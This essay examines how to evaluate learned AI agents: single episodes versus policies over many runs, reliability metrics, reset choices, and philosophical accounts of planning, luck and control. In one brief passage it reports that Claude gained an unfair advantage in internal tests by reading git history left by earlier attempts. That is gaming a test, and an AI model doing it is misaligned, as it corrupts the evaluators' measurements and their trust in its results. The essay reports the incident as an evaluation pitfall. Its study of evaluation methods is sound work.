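# Episode-level and policy-level evaluation of learned AI agents

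## What is being scored: an episode, a policy or a sequence

A learned AI agent acquires its behaviour through training and pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as editing files, clicking through web pages, playing a game or moving a robot arm. Episode-level scoring judges each run separately and credits the agent with the result. Policy-level evaluation scores the agent's pattern of behaviour over many runs, under changed conditions or across a chain of connected tasks. The two often agree, but when they don't, it becomes unclear what the test was measuring.

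Suppose two coding agents receive the same bug report, and each produces a fix that passes the tests. A benchmark with one run per task records a tie. The testers then restore the broken code and start each agent afresh, twenty times over. One agent fixes the bug every time, and the other fixes it six times. The first score correctly recorded that each agent had produced a working fix, but a single run can't describe the second agent well. An agent that succeeds on about 30% of its attempts will tie with a perfect one in about 30% of single-run tests, and in the rest it will look as if it can't fix the bug at all.

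The case is invented, but the same pattern occurs in real agents. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3, a system that operates a computer using the language model GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%. The same agent therefore both succeeded and failed on roughly 42% of the tasks, which is more than half of those it could do at all.

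### Episodes, policies and graders

The vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a folder of code with a command line. After a reset puts the environment into a starting state, the agent receives an observation, takes an action, receives the next observation, and so on until the task ends or the agent reaches a step limit. An episode, or run, is one complete interaction from the reset to that end, and its trajectory is the ordered record of observations and actions. In many environments each action also brings a numerical reward. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted.

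The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions given what it has observed. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPolicyGym*, write a policy without any randomness as

(aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = μ(oₜ, hₜ)

where oₜ is the observation at step t, hₜ is whatever the policy has kept in memory from earlier steps, and aₜ is the action. A policy with randomness in it draws the action from a probability distribution instead. Either way the policy generates episodes and is not itself one of them, and a random policy that starts twice from the same place can generate two quite different episodes. This is why Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, define the performance of a policy π as an expected value:

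f(π) = E[r(τ)]

Here r(τ) is the return of an episode τ, and the average is over starting states, the policy's random choices and the environment's chance responses. If the reward in the bug example is 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of a fix, which is close to 1 for the first agent and around 0.3 for the second. Testers can calculate this number exactly only in small environments with known dynamics. In other environments, they have to estimate it by running episodes.

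These terms fit a language-model agent with a little adjustment. Its observations are pieces of text or images, such as the instructions, the contents of a file or an error message. Its actions are messages and tool calls. Its policy includes the language model, the settings that control random sampling, the standing instructions, and the harness, which is the software that carries out the model's tool calls and feeds back the results. Changing the harness therefore changes the policy, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and model together. Wang and colleagues likewise rank pairs of models and harnesses, such as GPT-5.5 with the Codex harness.

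Within one run, the conversation so far serves as hₜ, but many agents also store memory as notes in a file. If the reset deletes the file, the notes are part of the episode. If the file survives, the next run starts from a different state, so the two runs no longer repeat the same task.

The grader is the program, person or model that decides whether a run counts as a success. A good grader checks the outcome instead of relying on the agent's claim. In Anthropic's example, when a booking agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Graders can also make large mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results. Among other faults, the grader had marked down "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after corrections to the test and a switch to a less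 restrictive harness.

"Policy" causes more confusion than the other terms because it has several meanings. Benchmarks that simulate customer service give the agent written rules about refunds or rebooking, and people often call these rules "the policy" too. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in such rules, got the customer a better result, and failed the test as written. "Domain rules" is a safer name for them. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "personal policy" to mean a person's general intention to act a certain way whenever an occasion arises. Every agent has a policy in the reinforcement-learning sense, since it chooses its actions somehow, but it is much harder to say whether any trained agent has a personal policy.

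### Repeats, variations and linked sequences

To go beyond one episode can mean three things, and an agent may do well by one and badly by another.

The simplest approach is to repeat the same task from the same reset, so that only chance varies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses such repeats to measure what it calls consistency. It takes the success rate p̂ on each task, calculates (2p̂ − 1)², and averages over tasks. The agent that fixed the bug twenty times out of twenty scores 1, and the agent with six successes scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. An agent that failed all twenty times would also score 1, so the measure does not indicate skill, nor is it meant to. Two other summaries of repeated runs are pass@k, which measures whether at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, which measures whether all of them do.

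Testers can also vary the task in ways that should make no difference, which Rabanser and colleagues treat as robustness. They make tools time out, reorder the fields in a database reply, or rephrase "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan", and then divide the success rate with the change by the rate without it. An agent can succeed on every identical repeat and still do badly on these variations. For example, it may have memorized the fix for this bug in training, in which case renaming a few variables might make it fail. Twenty identical repeats would never reveal that, because the variable names stay the same.

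In a linked sequence, something carries over from one task to the next, such as memory, files or the state of the world, so an early mistake can spoil later tasks and an early discovery can help with them. Wang and colleagues built EvoPolicyGym to evaluate agents on this kind of sequence. A coding agent writes a program that plays a small game or steers a simulated robot, receives a report on how the program did, and revises it, repeating this until it has used its budget of 128 episodes. They argue that most interactive benchmarks evaluate single interactions and so miss how an agent improves something over repeated attempts.

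In this design, the unit of evaluation for the program that the coding agent writes is one episode, and the program's final score is an average over 32 cases that the coding agent never saw. For the coding agent itself, the unit is the entire 128-episode run. Each leaderboard figure comes from a single run, so it is a policy-level score for the program but an episode-level score for the coding agent, because the run's connected episodes together make up only one sample of the agent's performance.

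### Where the reset falls

An episode runs from one reset to the next, so the testers' choice of when to reset determines what counts as one episode. For example, an agent might look after a company's website for thirty days. If the testers restore the site and wipe the agent's notes every night, the month is thirty episodes, and twenty-seven good days make a success rate of 90%. If they never reset and inspect the site on the last day, the month is one episode. The three bad days may then have had no lasting effect, or one of them may have ruined the final result, as it could if the agent deleted the customer database on day four.

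Joe Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of a 2023 report on AI systems that might deceive their trainers, distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the period over which training actually pushes a model to do well. An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that someone has decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. Carlsmith is concerned with training, but one of his examples can also be used to show that the ranking of the same two policies can depend on when resets happen. Each day, an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If the environment fully resets every morning, the gifts never arrive, so an agent that always takes scores 1 point a day and an agent that always gives scores 0. Over thirty days without a reset, the agent that always takes scores 30, while the agent that always gives scores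 nothing on the first day and 10 on each of the other twenty-nine, for a total of 290.

Resets also sometimes leave behind information from earlier runs. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, the log of past changes to the code, left by earlier attempts. The testers meant to run independent repeats but in effect ran a linked sequence. Links between runs can also lower scores. If several runs fail because the test machine is short of memory, those failures share one cause, and counting them separately exaggerates the evidence against the agent.

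### Capability, reliability and propensity

Capability is what an agent can do, reliability is how often it does it, and propensity is what it tends to do without being told to. Both agents in the bug example can fix the bug, but they differ in reliability. An agent that tends to run the full set of tests before it declares the job finished, without being told to, is showing a propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is displaying it successfully. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a weaker one can be very reliable within its narrower range.

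A more exact account comes from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They treat a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and of which more is always better. In the standard model from psychological testing, which they build on, the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the agent's capability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time.

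Propensities behave differently, because both too much and too little can hurt. The model for them therefore has two such curves, one rising and one falling, with a band of high success in between. One illustration is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious agent takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. Both miss the best option, even though they may be able to do the arithmetic easily.

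These distinctions are less firm than the definitions suggest. If capability means competence, both coding agents have it, and the twenty extra runs measured something else. If it means θ in the formula, the second agent has less of it, because a lower chance of success on the same task implies a lower θ. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, lists "lack of performance reliability" among a model's propensities, along with discriminatory bias and a tendency to hallucinate. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluations of generative models should start from a clear definition of capability. The bug example seems to support that advice, since two testers could agree on the result of every run and still disagree about whether the second agent can fix the bug.

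### The dispute

On the episode view, a single success counts in its own right. If an agent fixes a bug, anyone can rerun the tests to check the fix, and the agent's failures on other attempts don't undo it. For some purposes, one success is enough. A correct proof of an open theorem is correct however many attempts failed before it. Anthropic leans this way in its advice on graders. It recommends grading what the agent produced over the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers had not thought of.

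Defenders of this view can add that repeated runs are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task on all of a hundred tries, the most likely explanation is a broken task. If the grader is faulty, every run repeats the same error, and examining one run carefully may be more useful than scoring a hundred.

On the policy view, the tester wants to measure the policy, and a run is only a sample of its behavior. Someone deciding whether to use an agent cares about the next run, which will be a fresh draw from the same policy. One success shows that the chance of success is above zero, but the failure rate could still be almost anything. The tester also can't tell from a success verdict alone whether the agent succeeded because of its method or by luck.

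Anthropic's guide describes tasks that start as tests of "Can we do this at all?" and, once agents pass them regularly, become tests of "Can we still do this reliably?" This is sensible for a company with a product to maintain, but it leaves open which of the two questions is about capability. On the episode view, the second coding agent's six successes show that it can fix the bug, and its fourteen failures show only that it does so unreliably. On the policy view, all twenty attempts together measure the agent's success rate, and "can fix the bug" is just shorthand for that rate.

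## Planning agency and what a single act can show

The two coding agents differ in how often they succeed, and enough repeated runs will show this. Planning is harder to evaluate because it seems to be spread over time. Someone who plans settles a question today, leaves it settled, and makes later choices that fit the decision. If planning consists in this, even a flawless quick success may not show whether the agent can plan. Bratman gave the best-known account of this kind in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* and has developed it in later papers.

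### Bratman's planning theory

*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives two reasons why people plan ahead when they could, in principle, decide everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time and effort, which may be scarce when the moment to act comes. People also have to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities, which is easier when some questions are already settled.

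Bratman's example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he intends to take it, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Bratman calls a planner who never addresses such questions means-end incoherent. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine, since a person's plans have to be consistent with each other and with what the person believes. A cab and a bus are both consistent with his plans and beliefs, and only then does he compare them for speed, convenience and cost. When the time comes to leave, he normally does what he decided.

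None of this would work if he reopened the question of the flight every hour. Bratman therefore treats resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. In the summary Cullity and Gerrans (2004) give in *Agency and policy*, intentions must resist reconsideration and lead to action to carry today's deliberation into the future, and they must be coherent and consistent to support coordination. The resistance comes in degrees. In his 1987 book, Bratman describes one planner who reconsiders after a slight surprise and another who would need something like an earthquake (quoted in Makowski, 2016, *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*).

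How much a planner can reasonably resist reconsidering a plan depends on what she learns after making it. Suppose she has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If she discovers that she can't get in, she has to reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend what they believe they can't do. If she hears that the play is better than she thought, she has no reason to. Bratman is mostly interested in discoveries that fall between these, such as more expensive tickets or a string quartet playing the same evening. Reconsidering takes time and may unsettle other plans that depend on this one, so switching is worthwhile only if the gain outweighs these drawbacks.

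People can rarely work out case by case whether to reconsider a plan, so they rely on habits, which Bratman judges by their long-run effects. An invented example shows how this can lead to a different conclusion from judging single acts. Suppose something turns up on a hundred evenings that might justify a change of plan, and thinking it over uses up 5 units of value each time. Switching would gain 20 units on ten of those evenings and nothing on the rest. Someone who always thinks it over gains 200 and loses 500. Someone who always sticks to the plan gains and loses nothing, so she ends up 300 ahead of the first person, although she would have done better to switch on ten evenings. An observer who saw only one of those ten would misjudge her habit. But Bratman holds that she has to reconsider when it is obvious to her that switching is worth it and she has no special reason to distrust her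 judgment.

### Personal policies

A personal policy is an intention that covers many occasions. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) gives the example of a person who enjoys wine with dinner and also wants to work afterwards. She can work after one glass but not after two, so she adopts a policy of having only one. She knows that in the middle of many dinners she will briefly prefer to have a second glass just this once.

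Bratman argues that it can still be rational for her to refuse. The policy organizes her thought and action over time, whereas the passing preference concerns only this dinner, so the policy better represents where she stands. She also knows she would later regret drinking the second glass and would be glad to have refused it.

Watching her drink one glass at one dinner gives an observer only weak evidence of a policy, because she may not have wanted more or the bottle may have been empty. Thirty such dinners are hardly better evidence if the bottle was empty every time. The observer would learn more from a dinner at which she wants a second glass and someone offers her one.

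### An argument for policy-level evaluation

Bratman's theory is about intention and rationality, but it suggests an argument about how to test agents:

1. Planning agency consists in having intentions that stay fairly stable and that coordinate later thought and action.
2. Stability and coordination show only across different times and under changed conditions.
3. A short successful run covers little time and few changes, so it fits an agent that plans and also one that doesn't.
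4. To find out whether an agent plans, an evaluator therefore has to use policy-level evaluation.

Suppose two coding agents are fixing a bug in how a program handles dates. One decides at the start to rewrite the function that reads dates, and sticks to that plan. The other commits to no plan and picks whatever looks best before each edit. As long as nothing changes, rewriting the function keeps looking best, so the two agents have identical trajectories, with the same edits in the same order. They differ only if something changes midway, for example if both find a half-finished patch that offers a slightly quicker fix. The uncommitted agent switches to the patch, while the committed one probably continues the rewrite.

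In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum disputes this account of planning agency, holding that the theory of practical rationality should give actions the main role and intentions a far more modest one. If he is right, testers should perhaps focus more on how an agent's actions fit together and less on whether a stable state lies behind them.

Makowski accepts most of the theory but thinks it favors keeping plans too strongly. He separates inertia, a passive tendency to carry on, from reasonable stability, which includes a readiness to reassess. He also adds a norm of "plasticity", under which plans should be as flexible as the planner's surroundings require, especially where people often drop intentions without reconsidering them. An agent that never changes course would score perfectly on a test of inertia but might still be a terrible planner, so a fair test needs some disruptions that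 the agent should ignore and others that it should act on.

It is also unclear whether good planners succeed more often. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, argues that pragmatic benefits don't fully explain the norms of planning, which also reflect what a planning agent needs to govern itself. An agent that moves from one opportunity to the next could then be less of a planner and still succeed more often in some environments.

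Coordination can show within minutes, as when a coding agent leaves room early in a program for a feature it will add at the end, so the claim that stability and coordination show only over time is too strong. Stability is a disposition that an agent can have before anything brings it out, just as a glass can be fragile without breaking. Behavior will reveal it only if there is time and something changes. Researchers can also look for plans inside a trained network, which may not require waiting for a disruption.

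How much a success in one short episode shows about whether an agent plans depends on the task. Suppose agents that plan solve a task 80% of the time. If agents that don't plan solve it 40% of the time, one success only doubles the odds that the agent plans. If they solve it 1% of the time, one success multiplies the odds by 80. A puzzle that becomes unsolvable after a careless early move might come close to the second case. Even then, the success would be better evidence that the agent looked ahead than that it would stick to a plan under pressure.

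The weakest step in the argument is its conclusion that the evaluator needs many runs. If stability shows over time and under changed conditions, the evaluator needs long runs that include disruptions, but not necessarily many of them.

### Long runs and erased memories

One long episode can show an agent forming, revising and abandoning a plan. For example, an agent might spend six hours on the job of moving a company's records into a new database. It first decides to move them in stages. In the third hour, it finds a damaged table and changes the order of the stages. In the fifth, it learns that the new database can't hold one type of record, so it abandons the move and repairs the old database instead. An evaluator learns more about planning from this trajectory than from twenty quick bug fixes. But it is a single sample, so it can't show how often the agent would handle such a job this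 way.

Repeated runs also can't show an intention lasting from one run to the next if testers wipe the agent's memory in between, because the intention is lost too. Suppose the agent starts by rewriting the date function in all twenty of twenty runs. The policy, including the network's fixed weights, stays the same throughout and leads the agent to form a new intention of the same sort each time. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia who decided every evening to stop at one drink would behave regularly without keeping to an earlier decision.

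This objection shows that identical repeats can't reveal a lasting plan, but testers can still use them to study an agent's habits of reconsideration. These habits are dispositions too, and on Bratman's account, whether it is reasonable to stick to a plan often depends on them. Testers could estimate one such habit by placing the half-finished patch in each of twenty runs and counting how often the agent drops its original fix, even though no intention passes from run to run.

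The objection is more serious for personal policies, which are supposed to span separate occasions. A linked sequence of tasks seems the better test for these. An agent might write "always run the full tests before finishing" in a notes file that survives the reset. The evaluator can then see whether the agent follows the note on a later task when skipping the tests would save much time. It is debatable whether such a note is an intention or only a reminder that the agent happens to read.

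Bratman also discusses machines directly, using a puzzle from Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you really intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you sick but won't kill you. The money arrives in the morning or not at all, so by the afternoon drinking the toxin can only make you sick. If you are rational, you will foresee that you won't drink it, and then it is hard to see how you could intend to. Edward McClennen argues that you should be "resolute", which means forming the intention and carrying it out, so that you end up sick but with the money.

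Bratman disagrees in the case of people. A person who reflects on her reasons will find it obvious in the afternoon that she would do better not to drink. But he suspects that the designers of an artificial planner can build in whichever general strategy of reconsideration works best in the long run, and for some situations that strategy may be McClennen's. Drinking is then a pure loss if an evaluator scores the afternoon alone, but if the episode starts at midnight, the same policy earns a million dollars in exchange for an unpleasant afternoon. Carlsmith's example of gifts to the next day's agent had the same structure.

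### Planning as simulation

Reinforcement learning offers rival accounts that put less weight on stable intentions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes the field as a good candidate for a complete paradigm for the science of intelligent agents. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, applies this approach to planning, which it defines as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. The model gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action. The agent uses it to work out what different sequences of actions can be expected to yield, then chooses accordingly.

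The abstract's evidence comes from tasks with several stages. Suppose a left button leads to a red room 80% of the time and to a blue room otherwise, while a right button does the reverse. The red room pays 1 point on 60% of visits and the blue room on 30%. The expected values are:

left: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

right: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36

The tester then puts the agent directly into the blue room several times, and the agent learns that blue now gives a reward on 90% of visits. Left is now worth 0.66 and right 0.84. An agent that simulates will switch to the right button at its next choice. An agent that only keeps an average of each button's past rewards will stay with left until it has pressed right often enough to notice the change. On this account, planning can be complete within a single decision. The tester still couldn't distinguish the two agents from one press of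 the left button, because both press it before the change.

The abstract contains two objections to Bratman. The first is to his view that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning. If planning is deliberation by simulation, the intention can form no earlier than the planning. The second is to his view that an intention moves the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. In a simulation, the value of an end already depends on the actions that lead to it, so the agent selects both together. According to the abstract, this applies even to very fine details, so an agent chooses to get a drink together with the arm movements that will pick it up.

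The objection about ends and means has some merit, since a traveller may well choose the Sunday flight partly because the airport is easy to reach. The objection about deliberation is weaker. Bratman keeps deliberating after he has decided on the flight, when he weighs the cab against the bus. His intention settles only whether to fly on Sunday. He can also reply that simulation takes time, so an agent with limited resources needs some way to avoid repeating every simulation at each step. The two-button result shows that an agent uses a model, but not whether it also keeps to decisions it has already made.

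### Memory and temptation

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, another abstract for the same conference, supports Bratman's view. It describes an agent that must do something costly before Friday and can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, with a growing risk that something will get in the way. According to the abstract, psychological studies indicate that people in such situations can plan to act early in the week and then do so.

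Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doing the job carries a penalty of 10, missing the deadline carries a penalty of 30, and each day's delay brings a 10% chance that the job never gets done. Suppose also that the agent counts any penalty later than today at half its size. On Monday, it judges the expected penalty to be 10 for acting at once, 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 for waiting until Tuesday, and about 6.9 for waiting until Wednesday, so it prefers Tuesday. On Tuesday, acting at once again counts as 10 and waiting until Wednesday counts as 6. An agent that decides afresh each morning therefore keeps postponing until it has no more days to spare, whereas one that keeps to Monday's decision acts on Tuesday.

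The abstract rejects three replies from reinforcement learning. The first is that an agent that acts early shows that the job wasn't really burdensome compared with its other options. The second is that the agent calculates the rising risk and adopts a higher-level rule for controlling its choices. The third is that it simulates acting early and comes to treat a whole chain of actions as one unit. The abstract argues that all three treat every decision as one about the immediate choice and use memory only to supply information about the world, whereas resisting temptation requires a memory that preserves the commitment itself.

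This seems a better argument about people than about artificial agents. The temptation in the example arises because the agent halves the value of everything after today. Reinforcement learners usually discount by a constant factor per step, which keeps the ranking of Tuesday and Wednesday the same on both days. Such an agent could do the job early without having any temptation to resist. The argument does raise the useful question of whether the lists of steps that language-model agents often write and then reread function as intentions. A list does not function as an intention if the agent treats it as one more piece of information to weigh at every step.

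### Minimal agency and degrees of agency

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, requires much less for agency than Bratman does. He asks what separates the simplest agents from things that aren't agents, and he doesn't think planning is essential. His main contrast is between AlexNet, a program that learned to label pictures, and DQN, one that learned to play Atari games from the score. AlexNet received the correct label after each training picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. DQN's actions changed what it saw next, and an action that earned nothing at the time could be necessary for a high score later. Butlin calls behavior instrumental when a system produces it because it contributes to good performance over episodes of interaction, and DQN, unlike AlexNet, can learn to behave this way.

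DQN learns by adjusting its estimates of how much reward will follow each action. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the current estimate for taking action a in state s, R is the reward that followed, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount factor. Suppose one door in a game gives 3 points and ends the game, while another gives nothing but leads to a room with 10 points. The first time the agent collects the 10 points, its estimate for collecting them rises. The next time it goes through the empty door, that higher estimate enters the formula, and the value of the empty door also starts to rise. With γ = 0.9 it approaches 9, and the agent comes to give up the 3 points for the sake of the 10.

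Success here is measured by performance over an episode, but a single episode in which the agent takes the empty door doesn't show why it did so. It may have chosen at random, or a programmer may have hard-coded the choice. On Butlin's account, the reason lies in how the system learned, so the evaluator needs its training history as well as its episode score. Whether the agent had enough control over the outcome to deserve credit for it is a separate question.

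Butlin goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), arguing that systems which use a model to search ahead before they act are capable of something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks this standard is too low. He holds that calculating the value of possible actions makes a system more goal-directed, but that acting for reasons may also require having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

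Dung replaces the single question of whether something is an agent with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system can score high on one and low on another, and there may be no answer to which of two systems has more agency overall. ChatGPT scores poorly on autonomy because it does nothing until prompted. Planning is also a matter of degree. At the minimum, a system has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they lead to others. Higher levels require coherent plans over long periods. A quick bug fix could show at most that an agent meets the minimum, and an evaluator would have to lengthen the tasks to find where its planning fails.

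### Where the agent ends

Abel, Khetarpal and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that any measurement of it must be relative to a frame of reference. Two evaluators can watch the same behavior from the agent whose notes file survives the memory reset and disagree about whether it remembers anything. An evaluator who counts only the language model as the agent sees a system that starts each run with nothing and finds some instructions in its surroundings. An evaluator who counts the model, the harness and the file together sees a system that carries its plans from one run to the next.

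### What an evaluator would observe

The accounts call for different observations, and each identifies something that one undisturbed success leaves open.

| Account | What to observe | What one undisturbed success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Whether the agent keeps its plan through small disruptions, drops it when a change is clearly worth making, and fits later choices to earlier ones | Whether it had a plan or chose afresh at each step |
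| *Plans, Planning, and Intention* | Whether its early choices shift as soon as it learns that later payoffs or probabilities have changed | Whether it simulated outcomes or repeated what had paid before |
| *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* | Whether it does a costly job early although it could easily put it off | Whether it had any temptation to resist |
| Butlin | Whether it learned to take steps that pay off only later, and whether it searches ahead in a model | Whether the behavior came from learning, chance or a programmer |
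| Dung | A separate level for each of the five dimensions, including how far ahead it can plan | How it would do on longer tasks |
| Abel and colleagues | Its behavior under a stated boundary between agent and environment | Which parts of the system did the steering |

The same agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. An agent that runs a fresh simulation before every action will adapt at once when the blue room starts to pay more. But halfway through moving the company's records, it may also abandon its plan for one that is only slightly better, and do so again an hour later. By the simulation account it plans very well, but by Bratman's it lacks the stability that makes plans useful. Twenty identical repeats of an easy task would show neither the adaptability nor the instability, because nothing in them gives the agent a reason to change its plan.

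## Credit for lucky and unaware successes

An agent can form a plan, keep to it and reach its goal, and still deserve no credit for the result. Suppose a coding agent decides that a date bug is in the function that reads dates, and rewrites that function. The bug actually came from an outdated settings file held in memory, and saving the rewritten code happens to make the program reload its settings. The tests pass, and the agent reports that its rewrite fixed the bug. Episode-level scoring rightly records a success because the bug is gone, but most people would hesitate to say the agent had shown it can fix such bugs.

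### Right results by the wrong route

The best-known case of this kind comes from Donald Davidson's essay *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the result he wanted, but he didn't drop the man intentionally.

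Philosophers call this deviant causation. It threatens the standard theory of action, on which people act intentionally when the right mental states cause their behavior in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Agency* calls it the theory's most serious problem, and Joshua Shepherd notes in *The Shape of Agency* (2021) that none of the many proposed solutions is generally accepted. In the climber's case, the accident happens between the thought and the movement, but it can also happen after the movement. In another case Davidson discusses, a man shoots at his enemy and misses badly, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The coding agent is more like the gunman, because it made the edit it meant to make and the accident came afterwards.

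Alfred Mele and Paul Moser's *Intentional Action* (1994) adds flukes that are harder to spot. Ann hands out admission slips at an orchestra hall. Without looking at them, she gives men blue slips from her left pocket and women red slips from her right. One evening there is a piece of white litmus paper in her left pocket. Ann, who is wearing gloves, hands it to Harry, and it turns blue when he touches it with his bare hand. Mele and Moser attribute the coincidence to the difference between what happened and what Ann had evidence to believe was happening. A tester who counted correct slips would include Harry's and give her a perfect score for the evening.

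In another of Mele and Moser's cases, Mike wins $20 if he rolls anything but a double six with fair dice. His chance of winning is 35 in 36, but they deny that he intentionally rolls a winning number, because he has no control over how the dice land. They call this "statistically reliable luck". So on their view an agent can succeed almost every time without earning credit. Ann's case shows that an agent with a reliable method can still succeed by luck.

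In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Ernest Sosa calls an archer's shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt, as when a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back.

It is unclear what "because" means here. A clumsy shot would have missed even with both gusts, so in one sense the arrow did hit because of the archer's skill. Sosa later answered that the success must manifest the skill, and he treats manifestation as a basic relation that people recognize by intuition. He compares the shot to a fragile glass that is falling to the floor when a ray strong enough to shatter iron destroys it. The glass was fragile and it broke, but its breaking didn't manifest its fragility. The comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't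 give testers a way to measure whether a success manifests skill.

### Control as repeatable success

Shepherd comes closer to measuring control. His example is Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. To find out how much control Frankie had, Shepherd keeps the intention fixed and varies the circumstances. For example, the ball might come in a mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or Frankie's muscles might be slightly more tired. If Frankie almost never hits a home run in these variations, he had almost no control over hitting this one.

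On Shepherd's account, an agent's control with respect to a plan is its success rate across a well-selected set of circumstances, in all of which the plan helps cause the agent's behavior. The rate depends on how exact a success has to be. In Shepherd's example, a darts player named Bill aims at the bullseye 100 times. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on the standard.

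This gives Shepherd an account of "the right way". A success is non-deviant if it is normal for the agent in such circumstances, if the causal route leads to success often enough, and if the plan was among the causes. The climber's success fails this test if a fright like his wouldn't usually make him loosen his grip. The coding agent's success also fails if rewriting a correct function rarely fixes a bug elsewhere.

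Crediting an agent for one act thus means making a claim about many possible acts, which need never happen. Even if someone deleted a coding agent after its first run, there would still be an answer to whether it would have fixed the bug under slightly different conditions. Shepherd holds that control consists of whatever causal properties of the agent produce its success rates. Repeated runs are therefore evidence of control, and a tester who understood well enough how the agent works might need only one run, or none.

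Shepherd disagrees with Mele and Moser about the dice. He imagines Nash, a basketball player who makes 92% of his free throws. Nash can improve his chances by taking a deep breath or concentrating, but after he has done everything he can, he still sometimes misses. Shepherd concludes that reliability is the most anyone can require, and he accepts the unintuitive consequence that Mike has a great deal of control over avoiding a double six. (He puts Mike's chance of winning at about 92% as well, though it is really 97%.)

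This is hard to accept as an account of skill, since a toddler could do as well as Mike. Mele and Moser's definition of skill handles the case better, because it requires a tendency to succeed more often than chance. Testers can apply this by comparing an agent with one that acts at random. Nash would do far better than someone throwing the ball in a random direction, but Mike would do no better than anyone else rolling the dice.

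A low success rate doesn't make every success a fluke. Shepherd considers an agent that succeeds only 4% of the time. If its successes follow the same causal route as its failures, all the successes are non-deviant, even though each needed some luck. If the routes differ, he recommends splitting the set of runs. Suppose a coding agent fixed a bug in six runs out of twenty, and those six were the only runs in which it read the full error message. Splitting the runs would show that it always succeeded when it read the message and always failed when it didn't. That pattern could be a coincidence, because anyone who searches twenty runs for a difference between the successes and the failures will probably find one. A fresh batch of runs would show whether reading the message matters.

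### Choosing the circumstances

An agent's measured control depends on which circumstances are in the set. Shepherd requires enough of them that adding more wouldn't change the result much, and a clear statement of what stays fixed and what varies. Beyond that, the choice depends on what the tester wants to know. An agent's control might be 0.8 across one set, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third, and Shepherd denies that any of these is its real level. He thinks control is more like a many-dimensional histogram than a single number.

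A variant of Sosa's archer shows how much the choice can matter. Robin shoots at a target around a bend. Out of his sight, a swirling wind pushes the arrow off course, and then the arrow's tail grazes a tree, which puts it back on target. Sosa's account implies that Robin doesn't hit the target intentionally. Shepherd thinks people agree with this because they imagine that the wind could easily have blown differently. If the wind and the tree always do this at that bend, they are part of the normal conditions there, and Robin does hit the target intentionally.

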